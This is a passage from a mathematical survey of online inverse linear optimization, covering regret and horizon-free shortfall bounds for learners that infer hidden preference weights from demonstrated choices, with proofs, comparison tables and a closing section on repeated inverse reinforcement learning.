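Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider introduced this approach in 2017 using multiplicative weights, which requires the feature weights to be non-negative and add up to one. After a mistake, the method lowers the weight of each feature that the recommendation had more of than the choice, and raises the weight of each feature it had less of. The total shortfall is at most 2K√(T ln d), where K is the largest difference in any one feature between two items on a menu. The full version of the paper added gradient descent, which allows negative weights and any convex set of candidate weights. In terms of the same K, the bound for gradient descent can grow as √d, so multiplicative weights has the better guarantee when there are many features.

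Both methods need only a way to find the best item for given weights. Earlier inverse optimization mostly relied on convex menus, which exclude yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a refrigerator.

The first experiment simulates shoppers who spend a limited budget on 50 goods whose hidden values add up to one. Both methods had an average shortfall of about 0.06 over the first five rounds and less than 0.01 over 500. A learner that refitted its weights to the whole log each round did worse, with 0.29 and 0.03. Refitting therefore increases the shortfall on random menus too, though much less than on menus designed to defeat it.

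With 1,000 indivisible goods, the learned values stopped approaching the true ones at a distance of about 0.1 (the sum of the absolute differences), yet the recommendations became practically as good as the shoppers' own choices. Bärmann and colleagues also froze the weights after 100 rounds. The latest weights kept working well for the other 900 rounds, but the average of the first 100 weight vectors did much worse, presumably because it included early estimates made when the learner knew almost nothing. This is a drawback for online-to-batch conversion, because its guarantee applies to the average.

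A third test used a simplified road map of Chicago, on which simulated drivers took the quickest route between random points. With constant travel times, 60 drivers were enough to bring the shortfall close to zero, even though the map has far more than 60 road segments. The learner could choose good routes without an accurate travel time for every street.

### Keeping every past constraint

No learner can improve on the √T rate for arbitrary linear losses, but the losses here have more structure. A mistake in round t shows that w*·(xₜ − yₜ) is at least zero, which confines w* to one side of a plane. The learner's estimate lies on the other side or on the plane itself. Gradient descent uses this constraint for one step and then discards it. A more thorough learner keeps the knowledge set, which contains all the weights consistent with every choice so far.

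Besbes and colleagues obtained the first logarithmic bound this way. They give all candidate weights length 1, so the knowledge set is a patch on a sphere. The circumcentre is the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains the set. Let θ be the angle between the axis and the edge of the cone, at most 90 degrees. If the items on the next menu are at most 1 apart, choosing by the circumcentre guarantees a shortfall of at most sin θ, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

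Repeating this optimal rule every round can make regret grow in proportion to T, because some sequences of menus cause a substantial shortfall each time while revealing almost nothing about w*. Besbes and colleagues therefore replace the knowledge set with an elliptical cone that contains it, and choose by the centre of that cone. Each menu then either causes little regret or reveals something useful. The learner also skips the update when its recommendation was nearly optimal, which keeps the cone from becoming too elongated. For d features, regret is of order d⁴ log T.

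Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to d log T by using a centroid, or centre of gravity, as the estimate. They enlarge the knowledge set to include every point within 1/T of it, then take the centroid of the enlarged set. Grünbaum proved that any plane through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. Every mistake produces a plane that either passes through the estimate or cuts more deeply.

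If the knowledge set is narrower than 50d/T in the direction of the cut, the shortfall in that round is at most twice that width, so all such rounds together add at most 100d to the total shortfall. If it is wider, the cut reduces the volume of the enlarged set by at least a tenth. The enlarged set starts as a ball of radius 1 + 1/T and always contains a ball of radius 1/T, so its volume can shrink by a factor of at most (T + 1)ᵈ. Such cuts can therefore happen at most d ln(T + 1)/ln(1/0.9) times, or about 9.5 d ln(T + 1), and each adds at most 2 to the total shortfall.

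The constants are not small. With two features and 10,000 rounds, this argument gives a bound of about 550, which is worse than gradient descent's 200. At a million rounds it gives about 725 against 2,000. (Gollapudi and colleagues also have a bound without T, but it is exponential in d.)

The method is also very slow, since after T rounds the knowledge set may have T faces. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that finding the centroid accurately enough takes at least d⁵T³ operations per round, which is a hundred trillion for ten features and 1,000 rounds.

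### The online Newton step

Sakaue and colleagues matched the d log T bound with a learner that stores only a vector and a d × d matrix. They use the online Newton step, an existing algorithm that scales its steps by the inverse of this matrix, so that it moves less in directions it has often tested. The algorithm achieves logarithmic regret on losses with enough curvature. The loss w·gₜ has none, so they add a squared term:

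ℓₜ(w) = −η(wₜ − w)·gₜ + η²((wₜ − w)·gₜ)².

Ordinarily, the squared term could cost more than it gains. To see why it doesn't here, write zₜ = (wₜ − w*)·gₜ, the quantity that bounds the shortfall. It is never negative, and on the unit ball it is at most B = 4, so zₜ² ≤ Bzₜ. Since ℓₜ(wₜ) = 0, the learner's regret on these losses against w* is

Σ (ηzₜ − η²zₜ²) ≥ η(1 − ηB) Σ zₜ.

With η = 1/(5B), the right-hand side is four-fifths of η Σ zₜ. The online Newton step keeps the left-hand side to order d log T, so Σ zₜ and the total shortfall are both at most a constant times B d log T.

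The computation per round no longer depends on T. The step that takes the most computation is returning the estimate to the unit ball, which requires finding the nearest point under a distance defined by the algorithm's matrix. Standard implementations need about d³ operations for this.

### The second-order perceptron and the log-determinant argument

In March 2026 Sakaue removed this step. Only the direction of the estimate affects the recommendation, so there is no harm in letting it leave the ball. The resulting algorithm, CoRectron, extends the second-order perceptron, an older method for classification. It starts with A₀ = λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive number, and with ζ₀ = 0. In each round it does the following:

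- recommend the best item under wₜ = −Aₜ₋₁⁻¹ζₜ₋₁;
- observe the choice and compute gₜ = yₜ − xₜ;
- set ζₜ = ζₜ₋₁ + gₜ and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + gₜgₜᵀ.

This takes about d² operations per round, not counting the search for the best item. In Sakaue's experiments, it ran faster than the online Newton step and had lower regret.

The proof of the regret bound is short enough to give in full. Let R be the regret after T rounds. Since ζ_T is the sum of all the gₜ, R is exactly −w*·ζ_T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, weighted by A_T, gives

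R² ≤ (w*·A_T w*) × (ζ_T·A_T⁻¹ζ_T).

The first factor equals λ|w*|² + Σ (w*·gₜ)². Each term in the sum is a squared shortfall. Each shortfall lies between 0 and 2, so its square is at most twice the shortfall, and the factor is at most λ + 2R.

Call the second factor Φ_T. Expanding Φₜ in terms of ζₜ₋₁ and gₜ gives

Φₜ = ζₜ₋₁·Aₜ⁻¹ζₜ₋₁ + 2ζₜ₋₁·Aₜ⁻¹gₜ + gₜ·Aₜ⁻¹gₜ.

The first term is at most Φₜ₋₁, because adding gₜgₜᵀ to the matrix can only make its inverse smaller. The middle term equals −2wₜ·gₜ/(1 + gₜ·Aₜ₋₁⁻¹gₜ), by the standard formula for a matrix inverse after a rank-one update. It can't be positive, because wₜ·gₜ is the prediction loss, which is nonnegative. So each round adds at most gₜ·Aₜ⁻¹gₜ to Φ, and Φ_T ≤ Σ gₜ·Aₜ⁻¹gₜ.

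Determinants turn this sum into a logarithm. Removing gₜgₜᵀ from Aₜ multiplies its determinant by 1 − gₜ·Aₜ⁻¹gₜ. Hence

gₜ·Aₜ⁻¹gₜ = 1 − det Aₜ₋₁/det Aₜ ≤ ln(det Aₜ/det Aₜ₋₁),

where the last step uses 1 − 1/x ≤ ln x. When we add up over the rounds, the intermediate determinants cancel and leave ln(det A_T/det A₀).

The initial determinant is λᵈ. The final one is the product of the d eigenvalues of A_T, which add up to at most λd + 4T, since each round adds |gₜ|² ≤ 4. A product with a fixed sum is largest when all its factors are equal, so det A_T ≤ (λ + 4T/d)ᵈ and

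Φ_T ≤ L, where L = d ln(1 + 4T/(λd)).

The bound contains log T because each of the d eigenvalues can grow from λ to about T/d, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that growth. The centroid argument depends on much the same quantity, the number of times a d-dimensional volume can shrink by a fixed proportion before it reaches a floor of order T⁻ᵈ.

Putting the two factors together gives R² ≤ (λ + 2R)L, and solving for R gives

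R ≤ 2L + √(λL).

With λ = 1, the bounds compare as follows:

| Rounds T | Gradient descent | Second-order perceptron, d = 2 | Second-order perceptron, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 44 | 1,223 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 63 | 2,152 |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000 | 83 | 3,079 |

With 100 features, gradient descent still has the better guarantee after a million rounds, because its bound doesn't depend on the number of features. However, λ = 1 is a poor choice for that many features. With 100 features and 10,000 rounds, raising λ from 1 to 10,000 reduces the perceptron's bound from 1,223 to 206. A λ this large keeps Aₜ close to λI, so the algorithm behaves almost like gradient descent without the projection back onto the ball.

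Regret must grow with d. Sakaue and colleagues prove this with a series of d menus, each testing a feature that no earlier menu has tested, so the learner can only guess whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. This forces a regret of order d, but the items' length grows in proportion to √d. If the items have to stay in the unit ball, the same menus force a regret of only √d. The logarithm can be removed, however. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) cites a bound of order d from September 2026.

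### What a gap between the best and second-best items buys

None of these bounds directly limits the number of wrong recommendations, since a wrong recommendation may add almost nothing to the regret. Bärmann and colleagues add the assumption that every wrong recommendation adds at least some amount Δ. The number of mistakes is then at most the regret divided by Δ. (The printed corollary divides by √Δ, but its proof supports only Δ.) If Δ = 0.2, as on the commuter's usual menu, the second-order perceptron's regret bound of 44 implies at most 220 mistakes in 10,000 mornings.

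A gap also improves the regret bound itself. Consider the ordinary perceptron, which drops the matrix and recommends the best item under wₜ = −ζₜ₋₁. When the learner is right, gₜ is zero and nothing changes. When it is wrong,

|ζₜ|² = |ζₜ₋₁|² − 2wₜ·gₜ + |gₜ|² ≤ |ζₜ₋₁|² + 4.

After M mistakes, ζ has length at most 2√M, so the regret is at most 2√M. With a gap, the regret is also at least ΔM. Both bounds can hold only if M ≤ 4/Δ², so the regret is at most 4/Δ. For Δ = 0.2, that means at most 100 mistakes and a total shortfall of at most 20, however many mornings pass. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) proves a bound of order 1/Δ² on the shortfall and the prediction loss together, also independent of T.

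The assumption of a minimum gap Δ holds, for example, when each item is a bundle of goods and every good has a whole-number value, but the guaranteed gap can be very small. Two bundles with different values differ by at least 1, or by 1 divided by the sum of all the goods' values once those values are rescaled to add up to one. With 50 goods worth 500 each on average, the guaranteed gap is only 1/25,000, which makes 1/Δ² 625 million. Unless the real gaps are much larger, the logarithmic bounds, which need no gap, are more informative over the number of purchases a shopper makes in a lifetime.

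## Bounds on the total shortfall that do not grow with time

A bound of order d log T still allows the total shortfall to grow without limit. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junior doctor who learns from a senior doctor's decisions. Under such a bound, the total harm from the junior doctor's recommendations could keep growing throughout a long career, though more and more slowly. A horizon-free bound, which does not depend on T, would limit the total, so a hospital could decide in advance whether the maximum harm is acceptable.

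Gollapudi and colleagues proved in 2021 that the total shortfall is capped for arbitrary menus. Their learner's estimate is the centre of the John ellipsoid of the knowledge set (the weights consistent with past choices). This ellipsoid lies inside the set and would cover it if enlarged d times. Any cut through the centre halves the ellipsoid, so it removes at least about 1/(2dᵈ) of the set's volume.

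The proof avoids a dependence on T by measuring the volume after thickening the set by a distance r, chosen in proportion to the set's width in the direction of the cut. A wide cut may add a lot to the total, but the volume at that thickness limits the number of such cuts. Together, the cuts at thickness r add at most C r log(2/r), which has a finite sum over r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. However, the constant C is of order d²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, which is 10²² for ten features. Nobody knew whether the rule's total could really be that large, or whether some other rule had a bound polynomial in d.

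In August 2026, researchers showed that a learner can achieve a bound of order d on the total shortfall, which does not grow with time. By October, the bound was down to order √d, which no learner can improve on by more than a constant factor.

### Voting over a finite list of rewards

The August result builds on a rule for finite lists of candidate rewards, which Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. They consider questions with several correct answers, such as a mathematics problem with many valid solutions. The learner answers a question and then sees one correct answer, but is not told whether its own was correct. In the simplest case, the reward only marks each answer correct or incorrect, and the learner has a list of N candidate rewards that includes the true one.

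One simple rule discards every candidate that a demonstration contradicts, then gives the answer that the largest number of remaining candidates mark correct. This rule can make N − 1 mistakes. Suppose the commuter's learner has 100 candidates, and the true one marks only the pleasant route correct. Each morning, one false candidate marks only the fast route correct, and all the others mark both. On the first morning, 99 candidates mark each route correct. If the learner breaks the tie by choosing the fast route, it makes a mistake and eliminates only the candidate that rejected the pleasant route. The same can happen the next morning, with 98 candidates marking each route correct, and so on for 99 mornings.

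Joshi and colleagues give each candidate a weight, initially 1. The learner chooses the answer with the largest total weight behind it and, after seeing the demonstration, does the following:

- it sets a candidate's weight to zero if that candidate marks the demonstrated answer incorrect;
- it doubles the weight if the candidate marks the demonstrated answer correct and the learner's own answer incorrect;
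- it leaves all other weights alone.

The learner doubles weights without determining whether it made a mistake. In the commuter example, the first mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, and from then on the pleasant route wins the vote.

To prove the bound, let A be the total weight of the candidates whose weight the learner doubles, and let B be the total weight of the candidates that mark the learner's answer correct and the demonstrated one incorrect. The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so A ≤ B. The update adds A and removes at least B, so the total weight never rises above N. The true reward never loses weight, and each mistake doubles its weight. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed N, so M ≤ log₂ N. With 100 candidates, the learner makes at most six mistakes.

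### Votes at every accuracy

Linear rewards form an infinite class, so the learner needs a finite list that approximates it. A list of about (3/ε)ᵈ weight vectors is enough to put every possible weight vector within ε of one on the list. With a suitable tolerance in the vote, the argument above limits the number of rounds with a shortfall over 2ε to the logarithm of the list's length. The other rounds may each have a shortfall of up to 2ε, which adds at most 2εT to the total. Setting ε to about d/T minimizes the bound, which is again of order d log T.

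Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, removes T from the bound by combining lists of every accuracy into one vote. The method scales shortfalls to between 0 and 1. For each j = 1, 2, 3, …, it sets εⱼ = 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ and uses a list of Nⱼ candidate rewards such that every possible reward has a candidate that matches its shortfall on every item to within εⱼ. An item passes a candidate's test if its shortfall under that candidate is at most εⱼ. Each test at accuracy j starts with weight 2⁻ʲ/Nⱼ, so the starting weights sum to 1.

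The learner recommends the item whose passed tests have the largest total weight. Once it sees the demonstrator's choice, it removes every test that the choice fails and doubles the weight of every test that the choice passes but the recommendation fails. By the same argument as before, the total weight never exceeds 1.

At each accuracy, at least one test comes from a candidate within εⱼ of the true reward. Call this test the witness. The demonstrator's choice has no shortfall under the true reward, so it always passes the witness, and the learner never removes it. If the recommendation passes too, its true shortfall is at most 2εⱼ = 2⁻ʲ. Every shortfall above 2⁻ʲ therefore doubles the witness. If there are Mⱼ such rounds, the witness ends with weight 2 to the power Mⱼ, times 2⁻ʲ/Nⱼ. This is at most 1, so

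Mⱼ ≤ log₂ Nⱼ + j.

To turn these counts into a total, add up 2⁻ʲ over every j for which 2⁻ʲ is below a given shortfall. The sum is at least as large as the shortfall. (For 0.3, it is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/2.) The total shortfall is thus at most Σ 2⁻ʲMⱼ. For linear rewards, log₂ Nⱼ is at most d(log₂ 3 + j + 1). Since Σ 2⁻ʲ = 1 and Σ j2⁻ʲ = 2,

total shortfall ≤ d(log₂ 3 + 3) + 2.

When the weights and items lie in the unit ball, undoing the scaling doubles this bound to about 9.2d + 4 for finite menus. Finer lists are longer, but each contributes half as much to the sum as the one before, so the learner no longer has to choose one accuracy to suit a particular T.

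The proof does not require a linear reward. For a standard kind of neural network with p adjustable weights, Dewasurendra bounds the total shortfall by a multiple of p that depends on the size of the weights. This bound is at least 3p times the largest possible shortfall in one round, so with a million weights it improves on the trivial bound only after three million rounds.

Computation is a much bigger obstacle. For linear rewards, *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) gives an upper bound of (12T)ᵈ times log₂ T, rounded up, on the number of weights the vote needs. With ten features and 1,000 rounds, that bound is about 6 × 10⁴¹. The vote is practical in a few cases, such as when there are two features and the weights have known length. The candidates then lie on a circle, and the number of tests grows only in proportion to T.

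### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner chooses a reward estimate before it sees the menu, then recommends the best item under that estimate. The regret bounds in the previous section are all for proper learners. The voting learner is improper because the item that wins the vote may not be the best under any single set of weights.

Suppose a test based on weights (1, 0) has half of the voting weight and a test based on (0, 1) has the other half, both with a tolerance of 0.6. The menu contains a fast route (1, 0), a pleasant route (0, 1), a compromise (0.45, 0.45) and staying at home (0, 0). The compromise passes both tests because it falls short by 0.55 under each set of weights. The fast and pleasant routes each fail one test, with a shortfall of 1, and staying at home fails both by the same amount. The compromise therefore wins the vote, although no nonzero weights would make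 it the best item on this menu.

An improper learner can therefore give good recommendations without describing what the demonstrator wants. It may also be slow. A proper learner can find its recommendation with an ordinary route planner, but the voting learner has to search the menu for the item with the most votes, which a route planner cannot do.

### A fast learner with a cap of order d

In September 2026 Cai and colleagues published a proper learner whose total shortfall is capped at order d. They report that Cogentic, an AI system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result entirely by itself after an initial prompt. Three of them had proposed the problem, and the team checked and extended the proof afterwards.

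The learner resembles the second-order perceptron. It keeps an estimate wₜ, initially zero, and a d × d matrix Hₜ, initially the identity, which grows in the directions that the learner has tested. As before, let gₜ be the recommendation minus the choice, and let uₜ = gₜ/|gₜ| be its direction. After a recommendation that differs from the choice, the learner computes

sₜ = √(uₜ·Hₜ⁻¹uₜ),

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + (τ/sₜ) uₜuₜᵀ,

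wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αHₜ₊₁⁻¹uₜ,

where α and τ are fixed positive numbers. If the two agree, nothing changes. The number sₜ is 1 in a direction unrelated to any earlier test, and it shrinks with repeated testing.

The new step in the algorithm is the division by sₜ, which Cai and colleagues call self-normalization. Its effect can be seen with a single feature, where the matrix is a number h and sₜ² = 1/h. With the division, √h grows by about τ/2 per update, so sₜ² shrinks like 1/t² and its sum over all rounds is finite. Without it, h grows by τ per update, so sₜ² shrinks like 1/t and its sum grows like log T.

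The proof bounds the sum of rₜ = (wₜ − w*)·uₜ. The previous section showed that the shortfall in a round is at most (wₜ − w*)·gₜ, which is at most 2rₜ because gₜ has length at most 2.

First, measure the distance from the estimate to the true weights with the current matrix:

Dₜ² = (wₜ − w*)·Hₜ(wₜ − w*).

Substituting the update and expanding the square gives

Dₜ₊₁² = Dₜ² + (τ/sₜ)rₜ² − 2αrₜ + α² uₜ·Hₜ₊₁⁻¹uₜ.

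The second term arises because the larger matrix makes the same gap count for more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rₜ ≤ Dₜsₜ, so this term is at most τDₜrₜ. The last term is at most α²sₜ², since enlarging a matrix can only make its inverse smaller. As long as τDₜ ≤ α, it follows that

Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − αrₜ + α²sₜ².

Let R be the greatest length that the true weights can have. The learner starts at w₁ = 0 with H₁ = I, so D₁ ≤ R, and adding up over the rounds gives

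α Σ rₜ ≤ R² + α² Σ sₜ².

The remaining step is to bound Σ sₜ². The proof for the second-order perceptron used the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which can grow without limit. Cai and colleagues instead use tr(Hₜ^(−1/2)), the sum of 1/√λ over the eigenvalues λ of Hₜ. This trace starts at d and stays positive, so its decreases total less than d.

How much does it fall in one round? The formula for the inverse after a rank-one update gives

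Hₜ⁻¹ − Hₜ₊₁⁻¹ = τ/(sₜ + τsₜ²) × (Hₜ⁻¹uₜ)(Hₜ⁻¹uₜ)ᵀ.

The square-root function lies below its tangents, so √y ≤ √x + (y − x)/(2√x) for positive numbers. Klein's inequality extends this to traces of matrices. With Hₜ⁻¹ in the place of x and Hₜ₊₁⁻¹ in the place of y, it gives

decrease ≥ τ/(2(sₜ + τsₜ²)) × uₜ·Hₜ^(−3/2)uₜ.

Because uₜ has length 1 and the function x^(3/2) is convex, the last factor is at least (uₜ·Hₜ⁻¹uₜ)^(3/2) = sₜ³. The decrease is therefore at least τsₜ²/(2(1 + τsₜ)). Both τ and sₜ are at most 1, so this is at least τsₜ²/4, and

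Σ sₜ² ≤ 4d/τ,

however many rounds there are.

Now set α = R/(2√3 d) and τ = 1/(6d). Then α² × 4d/τ = 2R². As long as the condition τDₜ ≤ α has held so far, Dₜ² is at most R² + 2R² = 3R². But Dₜ ≤ √3R is exactly what the condition requires with these constants, so by induction it holds in every round. The earlier inequality becomes α Σ rₜ ≤ 3R², and hence

Σ rₜ ≤ 3R²/α = 6√3 dR.

If the true weights lie in the unit ball, the total shortfall is at most twice this, or about 20.8d. The learner needs about d² operations per round, plus one search for the best item.

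Often the menus vary in only a few ways. If the differences between recommendations and choices span only k dimensions, a version of the algorithm caps the total shortfall at 84k without being given k. It starts with a guess of one dimension, then doubles the guess and restarts whenever the observed differences span that many dimensions. The 84k cap is lower than 20.8d only if k is less than about a quarter of d.

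### The least that any learner can lose

The menus from the previous section that test one new feature at a time give an exact figure for the lower bound. Toss d fair coins and set each true weight to 1/√d or −1/√d accordingly, which gives a weight vector of length 1. In round i, offer two items, one with +1 of feature i and the other with −1, and nothing of any other feature. Any learner has to guess, so it picks the worse item with probability 1/2. Each wrong pick costs 2/√d. Over d rounds the expected total is

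d × 1/2 × 2/√d = √d.

Sakaue gives this argument for every T of at least d. It covers randomized learners too.

The problem is hard because the learner has to choose before it sees the relevant coin. Cai and colleagues study a version in which the learner also observes rₜ after each round. An adversary can still force Σ rₜ up to √d R, and a simple rule guarantees that the total never exceeds this amount. More informative feedback therefore would not remove the dependence on √d.

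### Reaching the square root of d

Later in September, Sakaue proved that the expected total shortfall is at most 2²¹√d, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem, assuming some standard results from outside the paper.

The method again combines evidence at many accuracies, now numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but uses matrices instead of lists of candidates. At accuracy k, each pair of items has a comparison matrix that acts on polynomials of degree up to 2·4ᵏ + 2 in d variables. The true weights correspond to a vector in the same space. Applying the comparison matrix to that vector gives a positive number exactly when the second item is worth more than the first.

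The learner does not know this vector, so it keeps a score matrix for each accuracy and uses these matrices to estimate how every pair of items compares. The estimates for (x, y) and (y, x) are always opposite, like the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors. This means the learner can assign probabilities to the items on the menu so that no item beats, on average, one drawn with those probabilities. It finds these probabilities by linear programming and uses them to draw its recommendation.

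The improvement over voting comes from the coarse accuracies. In Dewasurendra's proof, even the coarsest list contributes order d, because the logarithm of its length is already of order d. In Sakaue's proof, accuracy k contributes 2⁻ᵏ times the logarithm of the dimension of the polynomial space. While 4ᵏ is well below d, this logarithm is roughly 4ᵏ, so the contribution grows like 2ᵏ. Once 4ᵏ passes d, the logarithm grows only slowly beyond d, so the contribution falls roughly like d/2ᵏ. The largest contributions occur near 2ᵏ = √d and are of order √d, and the others shrink quickly enough on both sides that the whole sum is also of order √d.

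This method is unusable in practice. With ten features, the finest score matrix has about 4 × 10³⁸ rows by the tenth round. The constant in the bound is also so large that 2²¹√d is lower than 20.8d only with more than ten billion features. Sakaue did not try to optimize the constant, and asked whether a learner could reach order √d in polynomial time.

### Why the fast learner revokes its updates

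*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* answered yes in October by giving a proper, deterministic learner whose total shortfall is at most 12.75√d. Colosseum, an automated research system based on Gemini 4, found the entire proof, and the result has a formal proof in Lean.

The new learner modifies the method of Cai and colleagues, which can take only small steps. With 100 features, each update moves their estimate by at most R/346. If the true weights are at distance R from the starting point, their method needs at least 346 updates to reach them, even if every choice moves the estimate directly toward them. Longer steps would require larger additions to the matrix, which would increase the measured distance Dₜ too much for the proof to work.

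Larger additions also cause the learner to fail if it keeps them permanently. In the October algorithm, each addition is uₜuₜᵀ/(8sₜ²), and with 100 features the first step has length R/30. If the choices keep pointing in the same direction, each addition multiplies the matrix by 9/8 in that direction, so each step is 8/9 as long as the one before. All the steps together cover at most 9 × R/30 = 0.3R, so the estimate never reaches its target and the learner keeps losing something in every round.

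The remedy is to apply each addition only within a slab, the set of points within 4αsₜ² of where the learner made the addition, measured along uₜ. When the estimate leaves the slab, the learner removes the addition from the matrix and can again take longer steps in that direction.

Revocation also repairs the proof. Suppose that when the learner makes an addition, the true weights are still a distance a away along its direction. The addition increases the squared distance Dₜ² by a²/(8sₜ²). If the estimate then moves Δ closer along that direction, revoking the addition takes (a − Δ)²/(8sₜ²) off again. The a² terms cancel, and the net increase is

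(2aΔ − Δ²)/(8sₜ²).

At the edge of the slab Δ = 4αsₜ², so this equals αa − 2α²sₜ². The step before the addition reduced the squared distance by at least 2αrₜ − α²sₜ². Since a is at most rₜ, the step, the addition and its removal together reduce the squared distance by at least αrₜ. The same holds if the estimate leaves by the opposite side of the slab.

The learner must revoke each addition at exactly the right point. If it did so too early, the −Δ² term might not offset the loss from the step, and if it did so too late, the 2aΔ term could be too large. The algorithm therefore moves the estimate along a path, stops at each slab boundary to remove the relevant addition, and then continues in the new direction that the smaller matrix gives.

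Some additions are never revoked. Each of these leaves at most (9/8)α²sₜ² unpaid. A trace argument similar to the earlier one, with H⁻¹ in place of H^(−1/2), shows that their sₜ² add up to at most 9d. With α = R/(3√d),

α Σ rₜ ≤ R² + (9/8)α² × 9d = (17/8)R²,

so Σ rₜ is at most (51/8)√d R. Doubling this for weights in the unit ball gives 12.75√d.

In November 2026, Sakaue's *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* extended revocation to other sets of possible weights. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, and the demonstrator always chooses optimally, the cap on the total shortfall is of order log(d + 1).

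### How the caps compare

The figures below assume that weights and items lie in the unit ball. The computation listed excludes the search for the best item, except for the two improper learners, whose recommendations require much more than one such search.

| Learner | Cap on total shortfall | Cap for d = 10 | Proper? | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John ellipsoid, Gollapudi and colleagues | order d²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ | order 10²² | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
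| Votes at every accuracy, Dewasurendra | 9.2d + 4 (finite menus) | 96 | No | T to a power of order d |
| Self-normalized updates, Cai and colleagues | 20.8d | 208 | Yes | Order d² |
| Matrix weights, Sakaue | 2²¹√d, in expectation | 6.6 million | No | dT to a power of order d |
| Revocable updates, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* | 12.75√d | 40 | Yes | Order td² + t²d in round t |
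| Lower bound for any learner | √d | 3.2 | – | – |

Gradient descent has a bound of 2√T, which is lower than any of these caps at first. With ten features, the cap for revocable updates is 12.75 × √10, or about 40.3, so it is the better guarantee from round 407 onwards, a little over a year of daily trips for a commuter. For any number of features, revocable updates have the better guarantee after about 41 rounds per feature. The other caps take longer to become better than gradient descent's bound. With ten features, the vote's cap takes about 2,290 rounds, that of Cai and colleagues 10,800 and that of the matrix weights 11 trillion.

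They require more computation as time goes on, because the learner may have to keep track of one addition for every past update. A variant skips additions whose sₜ² is tiny, which reduces the average computation to order d² log T per round and barely changes the cap. It is still an open question whether a learner can have a cap of order √d with computation per round that does not depend on T.

### Menus with special structure

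Before August 2026, the only bounds polynomial in d were for restricted menus. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) gives a bound of order d log d for M-convex menus. The items on an M-convex menu are vectors of whole numbers, and any two items can each be brought a step closer to the other by swapping one unit of some feature for one unit of another. For example, the possible choices of exactly three fruits from ten form an M-convex menu.

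On an M-convex menu, an option is best if no single swap would improve it, so every choice reveals a set of comparisons. If a shopper choosing three of ten fruits picks apples, pears and plums, each of them must be worth at least as much as each of the seven left behind, which gives 21 comparisons.

A simple learner records these comparisons and uses any weights that satisfy them all. The argument assumes that no two fruits are worth the same. If a choice reveals nothing new, the learner's weights already satisfied every comparison behind it, so its recommendation was correct. Each mistake therefore adds at least one new comparison. Ten fruits have 45 pairs, so there can be at most 45 mistakes, and in general the bound is of order d². Oki and Sakaue use a volume argument to reduce this to d log d. If the learner takes the centroid of the weights that are still possible, each mistake removes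 at least 1/e of their volume. The weights with the correct ordering, which occupy 1/d! of the original cube, always remain, so with ten fruits there can be at most 32 mistakes.

Kitaoka covers a wider class of whole-number menus, assuming that the weights are non-negative and sum to one and that the best item is always unique. The analysis requires only that some set of weights, not necessarily the true ones, leads to all the same choices as the true weights and separates every choice from its alternatives by a margin of at least γ. For example, suppose two goods are worth 0.5001 and 0.4999, and the shopper can buy at most one of each. Under these true weights, the first good beats the second by only 0.0002, but weights of 2/3 and 1/3 lead to the same choices with a margin of 1/3.

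When menus consist of whole numbers within a fixed range, such a margin always exists, but it can shrink exponentially with d, which makes Kitaoka's bound for gradient descent exponential in d. The bound for the online Newton step depends on the margin only through its logarithm, so it grows like d², multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of the quantities.

For the same menus, the October result gives a smaller upper bound on the total shortfall, on the order of √d times the range. But Kitaoka also proves that the number of mistakes is finite, which a bound on the total shortfall alone does not guarantee.

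## Counting the tasks on which the learner makes a noticeable mistake

A cap on the total shortfall doesn't determine how that shortfall is spread across recommendations. A total of 10 could come from giving the commuter 20 recommendations that each fall short by 0.5, or 10,000 that each fall short by 0.001, which nobody would notice. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning, which Amin and colleagues introduced in 2017, counts only the recommendations with a noticeable shortfall.

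The person in this setting has background preferences that stay the same from task to task, with hidden weights w*, and a goal for each task, with weights v that the learner knows. An item x on the task's menu is worth (w* + v)·x. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to park a car. A reward for getting the car into the space is easy to write down, but a learner with only that reward might box in the neighbouring cars. Courtesy towards other drivers is one of the background preferences that w* represents.

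In each round, the learner proposes a policy and the person examines it. If the policy's shortfall is at most a tolerance ε, the person is satisfied and the learner gets no demonstration. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, or "surprised" the person, who then demonstrates the best policy. Nature chooses the tasks and may choose the worst possible ones for the learner.

Counting surprises has practical advantages over adding up losses. Each surprise costs the person one demonstration, so the count measures their work, and they only have to judge whether a policy is good enough, not put a number on its shortfall. Like the total shortfall, the count does not penalise the learner for weights that the tasks never reveal. If the same task came up every day, the learner could copy the first demonstration and never err again. (When the learner may choose the tasks, it can recover w*, as the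 same paper shows.)

Amin and colleagues present this as one way to address misspecified rewards, a common worry in AI safety. A designer who forgets to mention the neighbours' cars has misspecified the reward. In repeated IRL, the designer can leave such things out as long as someone objects when they matter.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

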